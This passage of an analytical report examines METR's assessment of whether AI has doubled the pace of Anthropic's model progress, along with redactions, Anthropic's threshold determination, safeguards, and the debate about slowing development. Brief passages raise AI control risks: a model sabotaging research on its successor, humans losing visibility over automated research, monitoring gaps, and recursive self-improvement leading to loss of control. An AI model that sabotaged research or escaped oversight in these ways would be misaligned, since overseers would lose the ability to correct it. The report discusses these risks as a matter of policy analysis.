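METR's two central figures allow a rough estimate of what AI contributed. A speed-up of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. So AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues published the same figure on 10 November. (Speed-ups arguably ought to be multiplied and not added, but that also gives about 1.7.)

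The RSP requires only that AI was plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, and causing 80% of the gain would surely count. On this reading, only the total needs to have reached two, and 1.9 is too close to tell whether it had.

The stricter reading of the RSP compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. Factors other than AI supplied the remaining 0.18 of the gain, so without AI the models would be improving at 1.18 times the old pace. The actual pace of 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. If AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI. METR's central estimates therefore put Anthropic well below its threshold on this reading, though right at it on the less strict one.

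### From October back to July

Both figures describe Anthropic in the autumn, not on 15 July. An average over about a year also can't show when the pace increased.

dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their forecasting model on the assumption that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, compared with 1.7 in November. A straight line between those points gives about 1.4 for mid-July. That leaves out everything except AI, so the total would have been somewhat higher.

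These figures suggest that Anthropic was right to say in August that the pace had not doubled. But Anthropic's private estimate at the time was just below a doubling, and the company had far more data than any outside commenter. An outsider who assumes that the pace rose gradually will always get a lower figure for July than for October. If most of the change instead came at once in late 2025, the pace could have been much the same in both months.

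### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger speed-up in their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average in October. In the February survey, the median answer was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled productivity.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. People voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues on Slack can normally see. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. For example, if nine people say 4 and the tenth says 84, the average is 12. Lifland and colleagues used the self-reports in one of their forecasts but warned that the reports might be too optimistic.

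Even if the answers were accurate, they would measure how fast people work and not how fast the models improve.

Cotra nevertheless found the figure of 12 surprisingly close to what a doubling would require. In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of progress means making discoveries two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work. Anthropic's illustration shows why discoveries have to come more than twice as fast. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a factor of 27, which is normally three years' worth of discoveries.

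If methods normally contribute twice as much as computing power, researchers need to make discoveries only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra converts the pace of discovery into an amount of work using the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to some power. The inputs are researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, each power is one half, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done.

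The result is very sensitive to the assumption that researchers' work and computing power matter equally. For discoveries to come 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to get about 6 times as much done if the weights are equal, 3.7 times as much if their work has a weight of 70% and computing power 30%, and about 21 times as much if those weights are reversed. Few people outside the leading companies have good data on which weights are closest to the truth.

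Cotra then adjusts the estimate upwards because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. When research speeds up, they run out of easy discoveries sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. In the past, the company could compensate by hiring and buying more chips. It is still hiring at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing boost to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary boost is about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

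Cotra compares a tenfold boost to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 isn't strong evidence that the pace had doubled, because Cotra assumes the doubling and calculates what must have caused it. With the same formula and equal weights throughout, a pace of 1.4 times the old one would require researchers to get only about three times as much done, before any adjustment for harder discoveries. The staff's answer of 12 would then look like a large exaggeration, which is quite possible in a poll of this kind. The comparison mainly answers the objection to METR's estimate that AI can't plausibly be helping researchers enough to double the pace, since the staff who use it say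 it helps them about that much.

### Is anything about to slow it down?

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also saw no strongly diminishing returns. These findings matter because the RSP's threshold requires a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

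Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders know METR's conclusion but not how close any bottleneck might be. dprkay suggests a few candidates, including cost. At OpenAI, the heaviest users among the researchers were using about $7,500 worth of AI a day in August, roughly double the amount five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can't double many more times before it becomes unaffordable, although companies could probably cut a lot of waste. Developers may also have little room left to raise the share of computing power they devote to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score.

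Cotra's point about easy discoveries is also a form of diminishing returns. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because AI might improve quickly enough to offset the effect. But it does mean that a doubled pace of progress would start to slow if AI stopped making researchers more productive.

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The best alternative explanation comes from another pseudonymous writer, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year and still in use when METR published its assessment. On the public version of the index, the best models' scores started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the speed-up, and Anthropic's showed none at the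 time.

Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist points out that this is visible in the public index even without the internal models. So each company had one doubling, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's doubling couldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic adopted later.

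This explains the timing well, and it is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But METR thought that AI was the main reason Anthropic had kept up its pace after that. A new training method might produce a burst of progress that fades as researchers use up the easy gains. However, OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own break, which suggests that a new method can support a faster pace for a long time. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for preferring AI as the explanation, so it's difficult for an outsider to choose between the two explanations.

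If nostalgebraist is right, the models were improving about twice as fast but had not crossed the threshold, because AI was not a substantial cause of the speedup. The comparison with OpenAI also matters because the RSP doesn't specify whether the baseline is Anthropic's progress or that of AI in general. Anthropic's new pace is faster than the one OpenAI had already reached in 2024, before AI was contributing much, but nowhere near double it.

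A similar effect appears in the revenue of the leading AI companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in 2026 is about 1.8 times as steep as in 2024. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. This would have happened even if neither company's own growth had accelerated.

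Google DeepMind's experience also gives some reason to doubt that progress had doubled. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This suggests that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without doubling its pace, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic may have had better models or used them better. DeepMind's position may also have changed since. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

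### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is fairly easy to check whether a model has succeeded, but the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the answer, which is one reason models have improved so quickly at coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

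METR tested models on some of this less tidy work in an update two weeks after the assessment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task that required models to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

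These results show that the models were still weak at such tasks, but not how fast they were improving. A model can improve a lot in a year from a very low level and still produce nothing that a researcher wants to use. But if progress on open-ended work had not sped up, a doubling in the pace of progress on well-specified tasks would overstate the change in overall AI capabilities, and Anthropic's models might be further from the threshold than their AECI scores suggest.

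## How much could METR see, and how much can readers check?

METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data than outsiders normally do, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can check that Anthropic's public models have been improving faster. They have to take METR's word for the scores of the unreleased models and for most of the evidence about what caused the speed-up.

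### What METR saw

METR read the private version of the Risk Report and called its access to Anthropic's other internal data "unprecedented". Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and from reinforcement learning, and the computing power used for training in each area. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would do on some of the same measures. It could ask staff to explain the numbers.

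Benchmark scores show that a model improved, but an evaluator needs this kind of material to work out why. Training records can help show whether the improvement came from more computing power or a more efficient method, and the people who developed the method may know how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion when this happened. The check would have given some idea of whether safety research is keeping up, which matters a lot if capabilities are improving twice as fast. Releasing the redacted material later would not fill this gap, because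 METR never finished the work.

METR did not run the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. Anthropic probably didn't falsify the records, since that would have been an enormous risk for a company about to sell shares to the public. A more realistic worry is that the records it shared were accurate but it left out others that could have changed METR's conclusions.

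METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This second conflict is harder to solve because everyone at METR shares the interest in keeping that access.

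### What Anthropic could remove

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both documents of 5 November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. If an evaluator lacked this right, a company could remove the best evidence from a review, and readers could think the evaluator never had any.

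At the top of its review of the Risk Report, METR wrote only that it had described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. At the top of the companion assessment, METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

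So the statement about a majority applies to the companion assessment, not the review. But METR reached both sets of conclusions in the same investigation. Its verdict that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold probably depends partly on evidence that readers can't see, even if Anthropic cut little from the review itself.

METR's companion assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the main items METR could not describe publicly were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

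The missing estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains in efficiency, are probably the greatest loss for readers. With those estimates and figures for computing power, readers could estimate the speed-up in the same terms as Anthropic's own illustration, instead of relying on the AECI, whose scale is disputed.

The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that has already happened, so Anthropic's predictions for its next model are some of the most direct evidence of whether it expected one. METR saw forecasts of this kind, but the public can't compare them with the August report.

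### Earlier reviews and the new terms

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports depended less on secret evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and judged whether withholding them was appropriate. In its May review of the February Risk Report, METR again saw non-public material but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published it. This omission mattered little to readers, because METR's agreement rested mainly on other evidence, and anyone who doubted METR's conclusion could have tried Opus 4.6.

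Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of the misalignment section or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it had the most power over, but a great deal from the companion assessment. There was less to remove from the review because METR had much less secret material in October. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, but may be able to publish a smaller share of what it learns.

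The veto could have mattered even though Anthropic never used it. An evaluator who knows that a company can block a review has a reason to soften it. A series of favourable reviews also gives readers little reassurance if the company could have blocked unfavourable ones. There is no sign that METR softened this review or that Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, and Anthropic had announced some new terms five days before their review came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides them with equipment and office space. A Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути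 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It also describes the publication terms, which the table compares with the earlier ones.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Documents of 5 November | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR can see | Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report | The private report, internal data and staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
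| Can Anthropic block publication? | Yes | METR mentions only a right to redact | No |
| What can Anthropic remove? | Any part of the review | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories defined in advance |
| What can METR disclose about redactions? | It disclosed that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Also whether it thinks they are justified |

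The November documents came out three weeks after the announcement, but METR's description of Anthropic's redaction rights fits the older arrangement better, because "any non-public information" is much broader than a few narrow categories. METR had started the study two months before the announcement, so the two organisations had probably agreed the terms by then.

The new terms might not have kept much of the evidence from being cut. The Ukrainian story lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models as examples of the categories. Anthropic's announcement also gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. If one of the categories covers that information, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts again.

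METR's right to say whether a redaction is justified could make more difference, because an unnecessary redaction is more embarrassing for Anthropic if METR can write that it wasn't justified. In November, METR passed on Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, so readers don't know whether METR thought the company had cut too much.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Bank inspectors also keep most of their findings confidential, but that system can work because the regulator has the power to make a bank change its behaviour. METR lacks that power and can influence Anthropic mainly by publishing, so each redaction reduces its influence more than it would reduce a bank inspector's.

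### Is the secrecy justified?

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This is an argument about safety as well as money, because if very fast AI research is dangerous, explaining how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse by helping others do the same. That's a good reason to withhold methods, and a fairly good reason to withhold the analysis of bottlenecks, since a rival that learns which obstacles didn't matter can stop spending money on them.

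The argument is weaker for totals. Suppose METR had written that Anthropic's efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold a year (these numbers are invented). A rival would learn that such a pace is possible, which is somewhat useful, but not how to achieve it. Readers would learn a lot about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety both favour secrecy here, so it's difficult to tell which one explains a particular redaction. But the company doesn't seem to have used redactions simply to hide bad news. It let METR publish details that a company mainly trying to avoid embarrassment would have removed first: the 1.97 figure, the private report's admission that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two, and the fact that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power.

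The main objection is that the public can't check the most important conclusions. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's RSP makes this more awkward because, for models past the threshold, it relies on an outside review to make up for a heavily redacted Risk Report, and most of METR's own evidence was missing too.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no assessment. He read METR as implying that its full argument was stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That is possible, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so the full argument could also be messier than the public one without being much stronger.

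Anthropic could share the evidence without publishing it if the problem is that rivals might read it. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, legally ordering it to hand over documents or testify. He thinks Congress should want to see the full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and requested the unredacted version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the missing information because it was too sensitive.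 White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

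Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason doesn't settle the matter. Rivals can't learn anything from a document that a committee keeps secret. Anthropic might worry about leaks, which become more likely with every extra reader, but White doesn't make that argument in the reply. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the information, so it evidently thinks some outsiders can keep it confidential.

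A second evaluator could also repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. A second opinion would be especially valuable for METR's estimate of 80%, because it is a judgement rather than a calculation. The estimate would be much more convincing if another team saw the same records and separately concluded that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, even if the public never saw them.

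### What readers can check for themselves

Anyone can read the RSP and see how Anthropic changed the threshold. They can also compare the August report's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the passages METR published from the private version.

Readers can also partly check the steeper trend in Anthropic's scores. Nostalgebraist pointed out that it is visible in the public version of the index, without any of the unreleased models. Readers can also test how much METR's result depends on the shape of the trend, as dprkay did by redrawing METR's graph. But they can't verify the unreleased models' scores on that graph, and those scores make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

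Outsiders have much less evidence about the cause of the speed-up. They can't check METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster, or see how METR weighed AI against hiring and better methods. They also can't reproduce the 1.97, because METR calculated it from figures in the private report.

Some of this will become easier to check with time. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the models it releases over the next year should gain about 29 points on its index, compared with 15 at the old rate. A gain of that size would be good evidence that the change was lasting, but it would take a year to observe and would not show how much of the change was due to AI.

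## Has the threshold been crossed since, and what follows?

Anthropic has since decided that it has met the acceleration threshold, and told investors so in revised share offering documents on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its review. The decision is based on what Anthropic expects from future models, so it doesn't settle whether the pace of progress had already doubled. But the RSP leaves the determination to Anthropic, so the safeguards the company planned for this point are now due.

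### From "not yet" to "met"

| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Models were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before |
| Autumn | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times as fast |
| 26 October | Share offering documents | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
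| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model had |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall pace |

The autumn estimates, which Mowshowitz reports from the two system cards, were more informative than the August wording. They don't show that the pace was still rising between the two cards, because "at least 1.5" could mean 1.7 or even 2.

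METR (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It asked whether AI had already sped up Anthropic's research dramatically while staff were developing the model and, separately, whether using the model would speed up research from then on. METR had access for ten working days and ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold.

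METR's two questions help explain why Anthropic's November statements look contradictory. At release, Anthropic can measure how much AI helped build the new model, but it has to predict what the model itself will contribute.

On 2 November Anthropic was already relying on its expectations for the next generation of models, along with internal measurements, when it wrote that it might soon reach the threshold. It added that no existing model had crossed it. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology news story, translates the passage. Eight days later, Zinner reports, the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The stated basis had hardly changed, but Anthropic had become more confident. It also deleted the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

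The system card for Mythos 5.2 came out the day before. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers a single model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. Applying the acceleration condition to a single model is still odd, because the condition compares rates of progress over time and one model doesn't have a rate of progress. Anthropic can sensibly ask whether Mythos 5.2 could replace its research staff, and according to the card it doesn't seem close. The filing is more useful for judging acceleration.

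Anthropic's early warning came about seventeen weeks late if METR's suspicion about July was right. It may have come roughly on time if, as most of the relevant researchers thought, the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

### How much does the determination settle?

Anthropic would need to forecast only a modest further increase to expect a doubling. METR's central estimate was about 29 points a year on the AECI, and a doubling would be 30. Even if the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much was 10% above METR's baseline, a doubling would be 33 points a year, about 14% more than METR measured.

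Zinner sees a good reason to let expectations count, because a company that waited for benchmark scores would always make its safety decisions late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and by the time a faster trend appears in the scores, the research behind the models tested is finished.

But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR can't supply these details, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic promised to publish more "soon" on overall trends in acceleration. A useful report would include the forecast behind the determination, so that readers could later compare it with what happened.

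Four days earlier, Cotra reached the same verdict as Anthropic, based on progress that had already happened. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. The weak point is METR's baseline, which is an average, whereas the RSP requires the fastest sustained pace. The observed pace could therefore be just short of the threshold even if METR measured it perfectly.

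Other readers doubt that the measurements can settle the question. dprkay's redrawn graphs show a lasting speed-up of less than twofold, and if nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, AI didn't cause the speed-up. METR wrote that its researchers and Anthropic's had "significant uncertainty" about how to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic's change of mind should carry some weight, because the company has seen all of the redacted evidence. In August it said the threshold had not been met, and it has since said that it has. The policy requires that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster pace, so Anthropic would have had little reason to declare the threshold met if its staff thought that a new training method explained most of the change. On 4 December the company also told the British MP Liam Byrne that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

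Anthropic announced its decision in a share offering document, which complicates this. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. IT之家 notes that sceptics could dismiss talk of self-improving models in such a document as promotion. Investors may well be attracted to a company whose product is speeding up the development of the next one.

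But US law also lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives companies a strong reason to disclose a risk before they are sure of it. Both incentives make a company more willing to say that it has crossed the threshold. Neither means that the statement is false, and making it committed Anthropic to expensive work.

Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A share prospectus alone is a poor way to give an early warning. Governments, other developers and safety researchers most need to hear it, and few of them read the risk factors in prospectuses.

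### What Anthropic planned to do at this point

Anthropic finished one of its four planned safeguards, jailbreak testing that had to match its public bounty programme, on 6 October, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. Participants in those bounties tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous content.

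This is real progress, but it has little to do with the danger the threshold is about. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons. Someone inside Anthropic who wanted to use its models to gain power over a rival or a government might not need a jailbreak, and a model that sabotaged research on its successor wouldn't need one.

Monitoring and security matter more for those cases. Both still had large gaps in August, which Anthropic would have had to close within about twelve weeks to be ready by 10 November. In the filing, Anthropic warned that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can easily understand and control them. Complete monitoring is meant to address this problem.

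The determination doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down, because the RSP doesn't require a delay when several rivals are close behind and some of them are careless.

So far Anthropic has promised mostly further study. Zinner quotes it as saying that it is "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and reports that it is still assessing the data and will publish more reports. If Anthropic keeps to its usual schedule, the next Risk Report should appear by mid-February 2027. A heavily redacted version would now need an outside review.

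Anthropic is also considering another change to the RSP, to keep people in control of frontier development. According to IT之家, the company wrote in the 2 November filing that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible.

Such a rule would be welcome, but it would restrict how Anthropic does its research without limiting the speed. A company whose staff chose only the overall direction of research, as in the case METR imagined in May, could say that people were in control even if its models were improving far faster than anyone could make them safe. The rule's value would depend largely on what Anthropic accepted as effective oversight. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice in one year, so it would also help if the company wrote the new rule before it would get in the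 way of its research.

### Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, separates two conclusions people might draw from METR's companion assessment in *Updates from METR report* (2026). The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they thought. The second is that once it does, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Davidson calls this acceleration an intelligence explosion.

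Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI research will be automated sooner. If the findings are right, AI already speeds up research more than Davidson had realised and is improving faster, so full automation is closer. Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast from Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on its use of AI. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations are fragile, because the last parts of a job to be automated are often the hardest.

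An intelligence explosion needs more than full automation. Davidson asks whether AI's improvement of itself could keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Suppose that one round of research adds 10 points to a model's score, and that the better model makes the next round, of the same length, worth 12 points, and the one after that 14.4. Progress then gets faster and faster. If the next rounds add 8 points and then 6.4, AI is still improving itself, but the gains shrink each time and the total never goes above 50 points. (These numbers are invented.)

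Davidson breaks the loop into stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

| Stage of the loop | How far Davidson's view moved |
|---|---|
| More capable models do more research work | Much stronger than Davidson had thought |
| More research work adds to the total research effort, despite limited computing power | Slightly stronger |
| More total effort produces more capable models | A bit stronger |

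The biggest change in Davidson's view concerns how much research work a better model can do. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of ordinary progress in a year, and Davidson would have expected adding so much research labour to take much more progress than that. This part of the argument depends on how much labour AI added, and the staff's own figure of 12 times is weak evidence. If the true figure is closer to three, better models have a smaller effect on research, and Davidson's view should change less.

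The most likely obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. In the most extreme version, extra research work achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. METR's findings count against this extreme version, because progress roughly doubled while the growth in training compute didn't speed up, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

But Davidson thinks more moderate views are more plausible, and METR's findings don't test them. Computing power might limit progress only once progress reaches several times today's pace. Some better methods may work only in larger models, so researchers can't discover them without bigger training runs. METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight does little to rule out these limits, because METR wasn't confident in it.

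In the first version of the essay, posted on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Six days later, the essay described the doubling as evidence against only the most extreme of these views. The softer wording is more accurate because the estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Davidson also has an argument for people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If it didn't, perhaps progress had become easier, so that the same research effort achieved more. That would also make an intelligence explosion more likely, because it strengthens the last stage of the loop. Davidson acknowledges that faster growth in hiring or in computing power for experiments might explain the speed-up instead. If nostalgebraist is right, a new training method may have made progress easier only for a while, which would be weak evidence about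 a loop that has to run through many generations of models.

 

Davidson concludes that METR's findings make accelerating progress more likely, but that it "could still go either way". Cotra says in the subtitle of her essay that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but lists ways it might not happen, including bottlenecks and errors in the estimates. Both extrapolations assume that progress will accelerate, which Davidson leaves open.

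Anthropic's determination doesn't settle that question either. The policy requires a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A rise from twice the old pace to four times could meet that requirement, even if a shortage of chips then stopped it. Such a rise would still leave the world far less time to prepare. In the first version of the essay, Davidson estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast without any explosion, and wrote that "we can't handle that".

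### The debate about slowing down

METR published its findings during a debate about whether to slow AI development. In June Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, that this was speeding up its work, and that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In August Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 policy recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They read the letter as claiming, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

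METR's assessment supports the employees' sense of urgency more than it supports that claim, since AI was still mostly helping people do research. But the pace had apparently doubled, so a government that waited for full automation before acting would be starting late.

In November, Amodei followed up the September call for a slower pace with more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

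Of the proposals, the waiting period bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company normally takes four months to develop each new model. With a 90-day wait, staff would work with the previous model for the first three months and could use the new one only in the fourth. The company could still improve its models by other means and use the time to test the new model. But AI's help would feed back into research much more slowly. A lot would depend on who decided whether a model was "much stronger".

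Critics can fairly accuse Anthropic of speeding up what it warns about. Chan and Huamani opened their story by contrasting the company's pace with its chief executive's call to slow down. The company did not immediately comment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the same contrast in Anthropic's business plan. He reads its core strategy as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

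Anthropic replies that pacing has to apply to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down alone. The argument for this position is serious. If one developer stops and three others carry on, those three will still build dangerous models, perhaps a little later and with fewer precautions. Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen something less demanding than letting METR study it for eleven weeks.

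But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that speeds up makes it more convincing for the others. The argument is also weaker for whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic is improving its models faster than its rivals, it could slow down somewhat and still keep pace with them. It might at least keep its strongest internal models out of AI research until its monitoring was complete, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than a general pause.

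Anthropic can't put much of the blame on its future shareholders, because outside investors will have little power to speed the company up or slow it down. Under the structure described in its filing, the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the board.

The proposals have also drawn the opposite criticism. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large developers can afford evaluators and legal departments more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would most hurt a company whose own models were already speeding up its research, and Anthropic says it is now such a company.
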